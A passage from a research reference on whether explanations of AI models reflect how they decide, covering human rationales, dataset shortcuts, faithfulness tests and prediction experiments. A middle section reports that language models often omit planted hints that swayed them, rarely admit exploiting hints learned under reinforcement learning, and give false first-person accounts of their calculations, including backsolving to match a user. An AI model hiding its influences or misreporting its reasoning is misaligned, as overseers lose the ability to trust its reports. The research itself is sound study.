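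Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, ran a larger comparison with five datasets. One was ComVE, in which a model has to say which of two sentences goes against common sense. They trained one copy of a model on questions alone and another on questions with human explanations attached. These are the accuracies for T5-base, a small language model by today's standards:

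| Dataset | No explanations | Explanations only in the test | Explanations in training and in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ECQA** | 57.2% | 74.6% | 98.9% |
| **CoS-E v1.11** | 60.8% | 61.0% | 80.3% |
| **CoS-E v1.0** | 69.5% | 64.5% | 87.8% |
| **e-SNLI** | 90.7% | 67.6% | 98.1% |
| **ComVE** | 88.0% | 52.7% | 94.9% |

The results in the last column are less impressive than they look, because the people who wrote those explanations had seen the correct answers, and many explanations give the answer away. Rajani and colleagues got a similar result, almost 90% on CommonsenseQA, and called the test unfair for this reason.

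Removing the explanations from the test shows whether the model has learned anything lasting about the task. Yao and colleagues did this with ECQA and the first version of CoS-E, and the models trained with explanations did worse than those trained without them. Sun and colleagues' model likewise got 57% of questions right after ordinary training, but 48% after training with all the CoS-E explanations and 38% with all of ECQA's. The models had apparently learned to depend on the explanations. In Yao and colleagues' tests, training a model to write an explanation along with its answer also lowered accuracy, from 69.5% to 64.6% on CoS-E and from 57.2% to 51.3% on ECQA.

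Yao and colleagues proposed measuring the quality of a dataset's explanations by subtracting the first column of the table from each of the other two and adding the results. For e-SNLI, the sum is (98.1 − 90.7) + (67.6 − 90.7), or about −16 points. CoS-E v1.11 gets about +20, even though it contains a lot of pasted text about rivers and valleys. One reason for the gap is that a model that already gets 90.7% can't improve by more than 9.3 points. The measure therefore depends on how hard the questions are as well as on the explanations, and Yao and colleagues caution that people may not consider high-scoring explanations good.

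Sun and colleagues tested whether explanations help when they don't give away the answer. They trained T5-base with CoS-E explanations for 5% of the questions and evaluated it on the 59 questions whose explanations add knowledge without revealing the answer. It got 60% right, compared with 41% for a model trained without explanations. They report the relative increase, 47%.

Part of the difference between the two models is probably just that the first had been trained on the explanation format. Both received explanations in the test, but the second had not been trained on any, and adding them reduced its accuracy across all the test questions from 57% to 46%. Training with explanations also raised accuracy from 46% to 55% on the 533 questions whose explanations contain nothing useful.

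Better evidence comes from QuaRTz, a dataset that pairs each question with a general fact. For example, a question about whether a box of feathers would be lighter or heavier than a box of bricks is paired with the fact that a volume of a denser substance weighs more than the same volume of a less dense one. These facts don't state the answer, but a reader can work it out from them. T5-base scored 71% without the facts and 82% when it had them for every training and test question. When it had them for 30% or less of its training questions, there was no clear gain. A good task explanation can therefore help a model answer the question it comes with, at least if the model was trained with enough such explanations.

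### Whether a rationale explains the annotator's own choice

Human rationales don't record how people decide either, because the workers behind e-SNLI and CoS-E received a label and had to defend it.

Some annotators probably disagreed with the label they were asked to explain. For *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, three of the researchers labelled a sample of items themselves and matched the gold label only 70% of the time on SNLI and 72% on CommonsenseQA. Their sample wasn't representative, and individual annotators matched the gold label more often when Bowman and colleagues built SNLI. Still, a worker who would have chosen another label had no way to say so. Wiegreffe and Marasović write that an unsure annotator's explanation may be "at best a hypothesis and at worst a guess". In CoS-E, many workers argued for the given answer by ruling out the others, which Rajani and colleagues take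 as a sign that even people found the questions hard to reason about.

Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend collecting the label and the explanation from the same person or, failing that, asking whether the person agrees with the label. Annotators would then at least be defending their own view, though they might still not describe how they arrived at it. In a study that Nisbett and Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position when asked for their reasons. An annotator may likewise choose "contradiction" because the two sentences feel incompatible, and only then look for a reason.

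People are also bad at explaining some tasks. Wiegreffe and Marasović doubt that human explanations can be of much use for discovery tasks such as detecting deception or predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. A worker who sees the label can always write something that sounds reasonable, but it may have nothing to do with what makes the label correct. Tan's point that everyday explanations leave out steps applies even to easy tasks.

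### What the rationales are good for

Human rationales are still useful data about tasks that people understand. The reason a race track contradicts a yard is a fact about tracks and yards, so it holds whether the worker thought of it before or after seeing the label. People can provide the examples of good reasons needed to teach or test reasoning about such things.

Asking for explanations can also reveal weaknesses that label accuracy doesn't show. Camburu and colleagues trained one model to predict labels from the hypothesis alone and another to write explanations from it. In the first 100 test examples, the first model got 66 labels right, but only about seven of the second model's explanations were correct. Shortcuts that work for choosing a label are much less useful for explaining it. This result is weaker evidence about today's language models, which can write a good justification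 for an answer they reached by a shortcut. But a model that can't explain a correct answer at all probably doesn't understand the task very well.

More careful collection helps. For VCR, a dataset of questions about images, workers had to pass an exam before writing their own questions, answers and rationales, so each person was defending their own answer. The creators turned the rationales into a multiple-choice test of whether a model can pick the right reason for an answer, and people score over 90% on it. The rationale is openly part of this task, so nobody needs to assume that it describes how a model works.

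Free-text explanations are harder to grade because an answer usually has more than one good reason. Wiegreffe and Marasović suggest collecting several explanations for each item and having other workers edit them. If the only reference is the sentence about race tracks, a grader might mark down a model that explained the dog pair by saying that a dog can't be in two places at once, even though SNLI's own labels rely on the same rule.

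## Tests of whether an explanation matches how the model decided

The hypothesis-only classifier is the clearest case of a model that human rationales can't describe, because the e-SNLI workers compared two sentences in their reasons and this classifier receives only one.

Gururangan and colleagues built their classifier with fastText, an off-the-shelf program that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and two-word phrases. It scored about 67% on SNLI, and 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets of MultiNLI, a later dataset with sentences from many genres. Always guessing the most common label would score about 35% on MultiNLI.

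The model could use other cues besides negation. "Outdoors" and "animal" point to entailment, because workers often made a true hypothesis by replacing a specific word with a general one. Neutral hypotheses tend to be longer, since workers added causes and purposes that the caption didn't mention. "Cat" points to contradiction, probably because so many of the original photos show dogs. The workers' instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, since they gave "There are animals outdoors" as their example of an entailment.

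Full models, which read both sentences, can use the same cues. Gururangan and colleagues called a test pair easy if the hypothesis-only classifier got it right and hard if it didn't. The most accurate of three full models scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers took this gap as evidence that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis. But some easy pairs are also easy for a model that reasons properly. For example, "animal" is a cue for entailment, but a model could also get a pair right by knowing that a dog is an animal. So the scores don't show how a full model decided on any particular pair.

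Newer data has the same weakness. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on pairs that language models wrote. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) found that "not" and "nobody" are still among a hypothesis-only model's strongest cues for contradiction.

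### Keeping or removing the highlighted words

When a model reads the whole input, researchers can test human highlights by deleting words and watching the output. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, did this with six datasets, including e-SNLI, film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments that may contain personal attacks. They trained four types of model on each dataset, from logistic regression to RoBERTa, a neural language model. Then they recorded how probable each model considered its own answer when it received the full input, only the highlighted words, or everything except the highlighted words. Two scores compare these probabilities:

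sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(full input) − p(highlights only))

comprehensiveness = max(0, p(full input) − p(highlights removed))

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Highlights that contain everything the model relied on should score high on both. Here p is the probability of the answer the model gave to the full input, whether or not that answer matches the gold label.

Suppose a model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.95 for the full dog pair, 0.72 for the highlighted words alone and 0.50 for the remaining words. Sufficiency is 1 − (0.95 − 0.72) = 0.77, and comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45.

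RoBERTa's average sufficiency on e-SNLI was also 0.77. Its comprehensiveness ranged from about 0.3 to 0.5 across the six datasets and was highest on e-SNLI. More accurate models didn't necessarily match people more closely. RoBERTa was the most accurate of the four models, but in five of the six datasets the highlights were less sufficient for it than for logistic regression or a random forest.

These scores need a baseline because even an empty highlight can score high. In one Wikipedia comment, "makes sense. have a good one," the annotator found no attack and highlighted nothing. The empty highlight had a sufficiency of 0.971 because the model answers "no attack" even for a blank text. Carton and colleagues therefore rescaled the scores so that a blank input gets a sufficiency of 0. If the model in the dog example gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.30 for a blank input, an empty highlight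 has a sufficiency of 0.35 before rescaling, and the 0.77 becomes (0.77 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35), or about 0.65.

A low score can also be misleading. In one e-SNLI pair, the premise describes a man sitting on a couch, and the hypothesis describes him "laying down" on it. The annotator highlighted "sits" and "laying", which are all a person needs to see the contradiction. For the model, these two words had a sufficiency of 0.002 and a comprehensiveness of 0.999, so its prediction depended on them, but they weren't enough to produce it. Carton and colleagues think the model hadn't learned that sitting and lying exclude each other. Another possible reason is that its training didn't include two-word inputs.

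To separate these explanations, they retrained RoBERTa on highlighted words alone. Its accuracy on e-SNLI's highlights rose significantly, so the strange format was part of the problem. But retraining produces a different model. The retrained model's accuracy shows that the highlighted words carry information about the label, which is a fact about the task, but not whether the original model used that information.

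Highlights can pass both tests even when the accompanying sentence is false. Suppose the worker highlighted "track" and "yard" in the dog pair, and a model answers "contradiction" only because of "yard". Keeping the two words preserves the answer and removing them changes it, so both scores are high. An experimenter would have to delete "track" alone to discover that it made no difference.

The e-SNLI workers weren't trying to describe a model, and people might do better when they try. *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align with actual model behavior?* (Prasad, Nie and colleagues, 2020) used ANLI, a dataset whose annotators wrote hypotheses designed to fool a model. When they succeeded, they explained why the gold label was correct and why they thought the model had got it wrong.

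The researchers then used integrated gradients to estimate how strongly each input word had influenced eight models, and correlated these estimates with the words the annotators had used. After they subtracted the correlation they got from explanations of unrelated examples, the best result was 0.21. For 60 examples, three experts read each explanation and marked the words its writer seemed to have in mind, which raised the best correlation to 0.39. For the large versions of the three main models, the correlation was only 0.20 to 0.27.

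These correlations show some agreement, but not much. Prasad and colleagues note that each explanation mixes reasons for the correct label with guesses about the model. If the reasons for the label lower the correlations, the guesses could be more accurate than the correlations suggest.

### Whether a label and its explanation depend on the same words

Human highlights come from outside the model, but when a model writes its own explanation, researchers can also test whether the same process produced the explanation and the label. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) trained T5-Base on e-SNLI and CoS-E to give a label followed by an explanation, and nothing in the training required the two to be connected.

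In the noise test, the researchers added increasing amounts of random noise to the numbers that represent the input words. If labels broke down while explanations stayed good, or the reverse, the two could not be closely connected. For a CoS-E question about what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, the model answered "have fun" and gave a sensible explanation until the noise reached a variance of 15. At 20, it produced a garbled answer and the explanation "a hamburger is a hamburger". Across the dataset, labels and explanations also broke down at about the same noise level.

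The masking test identifies the input words that matter most for each output:

1. Estimate how much a small change in each word's representation would affect the label, and separately how much it would affect the explanation.
2. Mask the top 10%, 20% or 30% of words for one output.
3. Retrain the model on the masked inputs.
4. Measure the damage to the other output, and compare it with the damage from masking random words.

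Masking the words that mattered for the explanation lowered label accuracy more than random masking did. Masking the words that mattered for the label also made the explanations worse. The model therefore passed both tests on e-SNLI and both versions of CoS-E.

Wiegreffe and colleagues describe passing their tests as necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient. Noise makes a sentence harder to read for any purpose, so it could disrupt both the label and the explanation even if separate processes produced them. In the dog pair, a model might choose "contradiction" because of the word "yard" and then write that a track isn't in a yard. "Yard" would influence both outputs, but the explanation would describe a comparison the model never made.

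They also judged explanations by their value for the task, measuring how much each one improved another model's accuracy on the original question. The tests therefore show that T5's labels and its useful task explanations depend on some of the same words, but not that the explanations accurately describe how T5 chose its labels.

### Whether training on human rationales makes a model decide as people do

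Training a model on enough human rationales might make it reason the way they describe, even if it didn't at first. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) tested this in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* by training more than 700 models. They started from six language models with 140 to 774 million parameters and trained one version of each to give only labels and another to give labels followed by human-style explanations. If the explanations taught a model to compare the two sentences, the second version should do better on pairs where shortcuts fail. One of their test sets is the SNLI pairs that Gururangan and colleagues' classifier got wrong.

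With little training data, the explanations helped some models. BART-large, trained on 1,000 examples, got 73.7% of these hard pairs right without explanations and about 1.6 points more with them. On another set of hard pairs, where several kinds of shortcut point to the wrong label, explanations raised its accuracy by 2.0 points. When Ross and colleagues shuffled the explanations so that each was attached to the wrong pair, accuracy fell by 1.8 and 2.5 points instead. The improvement therefore came from the content of the explanations, not just from extra practice at writing.

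With more data, the effect usually reversed. After training on 10,000 pairs without explanations, the smaller BART-base got 71.1% of the hard pairs right, but with explanations it scored 4.5 points lower. At 100,000 pairs, explanations still lowered its accuracy by 2.8 points. BART-large was the only one of the six models that didn't get worse on any of these measures as the data grew, although the T5 models had mixed results.

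The effect also depended on the type of explanation. For commonsense questions, ECQA's reasons for the correct option raised BART-large's accuracy by 2.2 points, while the reasons against the other options lowered it by 4.1. Cutting the longer explanations to the same length didn't remove the difference.

A model can therefore learn to write comparisons of two sentences and still rely slightly more on shortcuts than before. All six models are tiny by current standards, and within each family the larger one usually benefited more, so the harm may not occur in today's models. Higher accuracy on hard pairs would still be indirect evidence of how a model decides, because a model can get a hard pair right in more than one way.

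### Planting a cue that changes the answer

It is much easier to tell whether an explanation is missing something if the experimenter put it there. The planted-cue test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option, such as a remark that a professor favours it.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to that option.
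4. Check whether the model's explanation mentions the hint.

In these cases the hint probably caused the switch. An explanation that leaves out the hint and supports the option with, say, chemistry facts presents a task explanation as the model's reason. If the hint was wrong, the explanation is also a bad task explanation.

Turpin and others introduced the method in 2023 and found that language models' written reasoning often failed to mention cues that had affected their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises this work and a 2025 experiment by Yanda Chen and others on reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so in fewer than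 2% of cases.

Young repeated the test with 12 models whose parameters are available to download. Each answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six types of hint, for a total of 41,832 answers. When a hint influenced an answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% of the time (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% of the time (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Models acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency least often, at 35.5%, and acknowledged hints that invited them to agree with someone 53.9% of the time.

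The part of the output that a user normally reads is less informative than these rates suggest. Reasoning models produce a chain of thought, which the user may never see, and then a visible answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young examined 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint to a wrong answer, and searched both texts for words related to the hint:

| Where the hint appears | Share of cases |
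|---|---|
| **Only in the chain of thought** | 55.4% |
| **In both texts** | 32.3% |
| **Only in the visible answer** | 0.5% |
| **In neither** | 11.8% |

About two-thirds of the visible answers didn't mention the hint, although most of the chains of thought did. A matching word doesn't prove that the text acknowledges the hint's influence, since a model can mention a professor's opinion and then claim to ignore it.

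All these rates depend on who or what decides whether a text acknowledges a hint. Young reports that three classifiers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases. For hints that invited agreement, two of the classifiers agreed barely more than they would have by chance. Differences of a few points between models or experiments therefore mean little.

How often a model reports a hint also depends on the type of hint. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The result for helpful hints is harder to interpret, because a model that switches to the right answer may have solved the puzzle on its second attempt. Still, a model that consistently reports harmful hints may be much less reliable at reporting other influences.

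### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Planted cues test whether an explanation leaves out a known cause. Looking inside the model can also show whether it used the reasons given in the explanation. The best-known example is the addition problem from the start of this reference, which comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), published in Anthropic's online journal Transformer Circuits Thread.

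The researchers traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer through the model's features, internal patterns that each respond to something recognisable. On one path, a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92. On a second path, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activated a feature for sums ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

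The second path works like a memorised table of one-digit sums, and Claude uses it outside arithmetic too. The same feature was active when Claude predicted the year in a journal citation, which it could work out by adding the volume number to the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, so the feature affects Claude's answers.

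The researchers traced the answer again in the longer conversation where Claude said it had carried the 1. They found the same two paths and no sign of carrying.

Claude's reply is a task explanation written in the first person, which makes it a false claim about how Claude got the answer. Without the word "I", it would be a correct proof that 36 + 59 = 95, even if a calculator or a child had produced the answer.

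The difference matters for predicting mistakes. Someone who believes that Claude carries digits would expect mistakes mainly on sums that require carrying. With the two-path method, a rough estimate that is too far off could make the answer wrong by ten but leave the last digit right, even when there is nothing to carry.

Like Claude, some other language models have their own way of adding. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three of them in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* and found that they represent numbers as points on a helix. They propose that the models add two numbers by combining rotations, a bit like moving the hands of a clock. People don't write about helices or rotations when they explain a sum.

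### When the model needs its written reasoning

Claude had already answered 95 when it described carrying the 1, so the description couldn't have helped it find the answer. Similarly, a model given a hint in a multiple-choice question can copy the suggested option without working anything out. Written reasoning should be more informative when the model has to use it. If a problem takes more steps than a model can do internally, some of the work has to happen in the text, where people can read it. Young cites Baker and others, who argue that a chain of thought can be useful for monitoring a model even if it isn't a complete record of how the model decided.

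Anthropic's other arithmetic examples support part of this argument. When Claude calculated the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched its internal ones, and it kept giving 8 as the square root of 64 when the researchers varied the answer that a user suggested. Claude was also asked to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it can't calculate that cosine directly. After a user claimed to have got 4 by hand, Claude worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 and presenting 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Claude's reasoning changed to match it.

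Written steps aren't reliable just because a problem is hard. Claude needed to calculate the cosine but couldn't, and wrote plausible steps anyway. The steps for the square root were reliable because Claude could carry them out and its answer depended on them. Young describes a way to test this dependence without looking inside the model. Lanham and others cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. The effect varied considerably between tasks.

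*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention planted cues significantly more often than non-reasoning models. We would expect this if reasoning models make more use of what they write, but the paper suggests another cause, that rewarding correct answers during training encourages faithfulness. Young's results also show that reasoning models differ widely from one another.

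A model may also use its reasoning without mentioning the hint that shaped it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) divides a hint's effect into a direct part and an indirect part that works through the written reasoning. In one example, a hint led a model to interpret "electrical path" as a physical path that must stay clear. The model never mentioned the hint, but this odd reading led it to the answer the hint suggested. A person who read the reasoning could see where the argument went wrong, but not that the hint was the cause.

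If a hint works through the reasoning, its effect may come from one bad step or build up over many small ones. *Thought Branches* (2025) proposes telling these apart by stopping a chain of thought at different points and having the model continue from each one many times. If the hinted answer suddenly becomes much more common after a certain sentence, that sentence probably mattered.

A model's later summary of its reasoning may still be untrustworthy. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted sentences into models' chains of thought. One sentence told the model to leave Einstein out of its answer because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted the name, and another gave hatred of humans as the reason for leaving him out. The inserted reasoning changed the answers, but the models didn't disclose its influence. The argument that models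 need their reasoning therefore supports reading the chain of thought itself much more than it supports trusting explanations that a model writes afterwards.

### Unfaithful explanations that still help

No single test settles whether an explanation is faithful, and Young notes that different measures can disagree even on the same data. Developers haven't agreed on a standard set of tests. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both publish some results on the faithfulness of their models' reasoning but measure it differently, and Google DeepMind doesn't report it systematically in its safety framework reports. No leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of tests.

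An explanation that fails a test can still be useful for prediction. Someone who believes that Claude adds by carrying digits will correctly predict its answer to 36 + 59, which is 95, and to every other sum it gets right. The explanation is wrong about the method, but carrying digits usually gives the same answer as the method Claude uses.

An explanation is more likely to mislead if it leaves out a hint that influenced the model's answer. Suppose a model would normally choose B but switches to C when a professor recommends it. The model then gives a chemical reason for C. A reader who accepts this reason will wrongly expect the model to choose C without the professor's recommendation. But the same reader may predict the model's answer correctly if the recommendation stays in the prompt and only the wording of the question changes.

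An explanation can pass a test and still not be useful. A complete list of the features that were active while Claude added two numbers could be accurate, but few people could use it to predict Claude's answer to the next sum.

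## Experiments in which people predict a model's answers

When people are asked to predict a model's answers as a test of explanations, they can do well or badly for reasons unrelated to the explanations. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed an experiment to isolate the effect of the explanations, and it is a useful standard for judging other experiments of this kind.

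### Isolating the effect of an explanation

Hase and Bansal made four choices, each of which prevents a misleading result:

| Choice | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| **People never see an explanation of the answer they have to predict.** | Many explanations give the answer away. Some even display the model's predicted probabilities. |
| **People first make the same predictions without explanations.** | Examples of a model's answers teach people something on their own, and the explanations would get the credit. |
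| **The model is wrong on half of the test inputs.** | People who know the task could otherwise score well by always giving the right answer. |
| **People have to answer every question.** | If they could skip questions, an explanation that applied to very few inputs could get a high score on those few. |

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One model classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

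In the forward test, people studied 16 inputs with the model's answers and predicted its answers to new inputs. They then studied the same 16 inputs with explanations and made the predictions again. The counterfactual test used changed inputs as described earlier, except that people also saw the original input's correct label. The model gave half of the changed inputs the same answer as the original, so always repeating that answer would score 50%.

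Hase and Bansal compared five types of explanation, all derived from a model:

- LIME approximates the model's behaviour near one input with a simple weighted sum, and lists the words or facts with the largest weights.
- Anchor gives a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the model nearly always gives the same answer.
- Prototype shows a known example that the model treats as similar.
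- Decision Boundary edits the input step by step until the answer changes.
- Composite combines the other four.

This table shows how many percentage points each type added to people's accuracy. The first two columns and the last two divide the same responses in different ways:

| | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy without explanations** | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
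| **LIME** | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| **Anchor** | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| **Prototype** | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| **Decision Boundary** | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| **Composite** | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two results in bold are statistically significant at the 5% level. With 20 comparisons, we would expect about one such result by chance, so these two are weak evidence. The experiment was also too small to show that the other explanations don't work, because the margins of error are roughly 8 to 13 points in each direction and a real gain of five points could easily go undetected.

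Memory may explain part of the difference between the tests. In the forward test, people couldn't look back at the explained examples while they made predictions, and some said they found it hard to remember what they had learned. In the counterfactual test, they could see the explanation as they made each prediction.

An accurate explanation can also leave out information people need to predict the model's answers. The model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor's explanation was only the word "bittersweet". The changed version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and altered two other words, and the model classified it as negative. Anchor's rule covers only sentences that contain "bittersweet", so it gave people no basis for predicting this answer. After seeing an explanation of any type, people answered this question correctly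 in only seven of 13 responses.

Hase and Bansal also had people rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". These ratings didn't noticeably track how much the explanations helped people predict the system's answers. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Composite explanations were among the highest rated, but they raised accuracy on the income records by only 0.3 points. Hase and Bansal caution that they haven't shown there is no relationship. Still, an experimenter who only asked people which explanations they found informative could easily choose less useful ones.

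### Predicting an answer and changing it

People may learn something real about a model and still be unable to predict its answers. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) tested this with models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake, the task Lai and colleagues also studied. People are poor at this task, so participants couldn't predict the model's answers well by working out the right answers themselves.

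Each of the 173 participants guessed the model's answer to a review and then edited the review to lower the model's confidence in that answer. They could watch the confidence change as they typed. Explanations appeared during practice but not in the test.

No explanation reliably improved people's guesses, which were right between 53% and 61% of the time on average. Arora and colleagues consider this a stronger negative result than earlier ones, because their participants could try any edit and see how the model responded.

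Some explanations did help people to change the model's answer, though LIME's highlights didn't. With BERT, a neural language model, participants who had practised without explanations changed the answer on 12% of the test reviews. Those who had practised with highlighted words and a list of the 20 words most strongly associated with each answer changed it on 32%.

Arora and colleagues trained a much simpler model to copy BERT's answers, which it did 88% of the time, and took the successful word list from that model. So an approximate description of BERT's general behavior was more useful than LIME's explanations of individual answers. People need to know only a few important words to change an answer, but they have to judge the combined effect of all the words in a review to predict it.

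### Predicting when a model will fail

Balanced questions show whether people can predict a model's answers when it is often wrong. Other researchers have asked people directly whether a model will fail.

*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) used a visual question answering (VQA) model nicknamed Vicki, which answers questions about images. Vicki had strong tendencies, such as answering "no" to "Is it raining?" regardless of the image. When asked the colour of a soda can, it might name the main colour in the picture even if there was no can.

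The 280 participants each saw one question paired with 100 different images. Some predicted whether Vicki would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. In the groups with feedback, people learned after each of the first 50 predictions whether they were right. Nobody got feedback on the last 50, which gave these results:

| | Will Vicki be right? | What will Vicki answer? |
|---|---|---|
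| **A simple strategy** | 58% (always say yes) | 31% (always give Vicki's most common answer to that question) |
| **People without feedback** | 63% | 21% |
| **People with feedback** | 76% | 51% |

Explanations made no significant difference to either kind of prediction. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried bar charts of Vicki's confidence in its five most likely answers, with the answers hidden, and two kinds of heat map showing which parts of the image Vicki used. They showed these during practice, the test or both. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

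The bar charts probably contained little useful information. A small neural network given only the five confidence scores predicted Vicki's failures with 61% accuracy, barely better than always predicting that Vicki would be right. The heat maps contained more information, since a network given one kind of heat map and the question reached 73%. But that network was trained on tens of thousands of examples, while people had 50.

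Feedback worked because it taught people about the model. They learned, for example, that Vicki answers "What time is it?" with words like "daytime" instead of clock times, and they didn't need to be told why. An informal comparison in *It Takes Two to Tango* (2017), an earlier paper on the same model, also suggests that familiarity matters. A researcher who worked on visual question answering predicted Vicki's failures with 80% accuracy, while a researcher from another area of computer vision got 60%. This evidence is anecdotal because the comparison included only one person of each kind.

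*A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020) reports a more positive result with a different system. The researchers divided 90 people into a control group and five groups given different explanations, including heat maps, outlines of the objects the system attended to and short descriptions of those objects. Participants predicted whether the system would be right and then saw its answer and the correct one, so all of them got feedback throughout.

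People with explanations made more accurate predictions overall. The improvement was statistically significant when the system was wrong but not when it was right. This is encouraging because users most need to anticipate failures. But the 10,513 predictions came from only 15 people per group. If the statistical test treated every prediction as independent, it overstated how certain the result is.

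In this experiment, higher helpfulness ratings for an explanation went with better predictions when the system was right, but with worse predictions when it was wrong. An explanation that makes the system look competent leads people to predict that the system will be right, whether or not it is.

*Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes* (Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl, 2022) explained a text-based question-answering system by breaking each question into simpler ones and showing how the system answered those. For example, "Who is the mother of the businessman who co-founded a certain company?" becomes "Who is the businessman who co-founded the company?" and "Who is his mother?" The system answered 85% of these simpler questions correctly when it got the main question right, and 64% when it got the main question wrong.

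Xie and colleagues tested 50 people on 100 questions, half of which the system had answered correctly. When the system's main answer was hidden, people who saw the simpler questions and answers predicted whether it was correct with 53% accuracy, close to chance. Adding the passage that contained the facts raised this to 57%, not a significant improvement. This is a poor result because the last of the simpler answers can reveal the hidden one, as it does in the example about the mother. Participants still expected the system to be right about three-quarters of the time. They could use a wrong simpler answer as a warning only if they recognised that it was wrong, which takes knowledge of the task.

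### Guessing which mistake a model made

Shen and Huang (2020) found in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* that explanations can make predictions worse. They told people that an image classifier had mislabelled a photo, gave them the correct label and asked them to pick the classifier's wrong label from five options. Some participants also saw five heat maps or masked images showing which parts of the photo had mattered most.

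In the first experiment, accuracy was 81% without these explanations and 73% with them. The two conditions used different photos, and many workers took part in both. The second experiment fixed both problems by using the same 200 new photos for separate groups of workers, and the explanations again did harm. Shen and Huang sorted the photos by the probable cause of the classifier's mistake:

| Probable cause of the mistake | Photos | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
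|---|---|---|---|
| **The classifier used only part of the object** | 44 | 52% | 57% |
| **It labelled a different object in the photo** | 20 | 71% | 74% |
| **It confused two things that look alike** | 112 | 84% | 66% |
| **It relied on the background** | 18 | 59% | 41% |
| **The gold label was itself doubtful** | 6 | 77% | 67% |
| **All photos** | 200 | 73% | 63% |

The falls for similar-looking objects and for backgrounds were significant in both experiments. The small gains in the first two rows were not.

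People did well without explanations because four of the five options were random labels from a list of 1,000. If the classifier mislabeled an object as something similar, participants could usually look at the photo and pick the option that resembled the object. A heat map shows which parts of the photo influenced the classifier but not which label it gave, so it added little to what people could already see and may have distracted them.

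When the background misled the classifier, people's accuracy fell by about 20 points with the maps in both experiments. In one such photo, the classifier predicted "shower curtain" in a bathroom that didn't have one. The drop is surprising because a map that highlights the bathroom should help people guess the classifier's answer. Shen and Huang suggest that the methods behind the maps may work poorly in the cases where the classifier fails. The second experiment included only 18 photos of this type, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

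### Why the results differ

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments asked for different kinds of prediction. Alipour and colleagues found that explanations helped participants notice when a model failed. Shen and Huang's participants already knew that the classifier was wrong, so the maps could only help them work out what mistake it had made.

The two experiments on visual question answering tested the same thing, but explanations had less to add in Chandrasekaran and colleagues' experiment. Each participant got a single question 100 times, so feedback alone could teach them how Vicki usually answered it. Alipour and colleagues drew on almost 4,000 combinations of image and question and left out yes-or-no and counting questions, so the model's habits would have been harder to learn from feedback.

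The explanations differed too. Some of those from Alipour and colleagues combined the system's attention with labels and descriptions that people had written for the images. A reader who sees that a system attended to "blue sky" when the question was about a dog can guess that it will fail, which is the relevance check Chen and colleagues described. But groups that saw only heat maps also improved, so the human-written labels and descriptions can't fully explain the improvement. None of these experiments varied the features one at a time, so it's unclear which matters most.

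### Predicting answers to related questions

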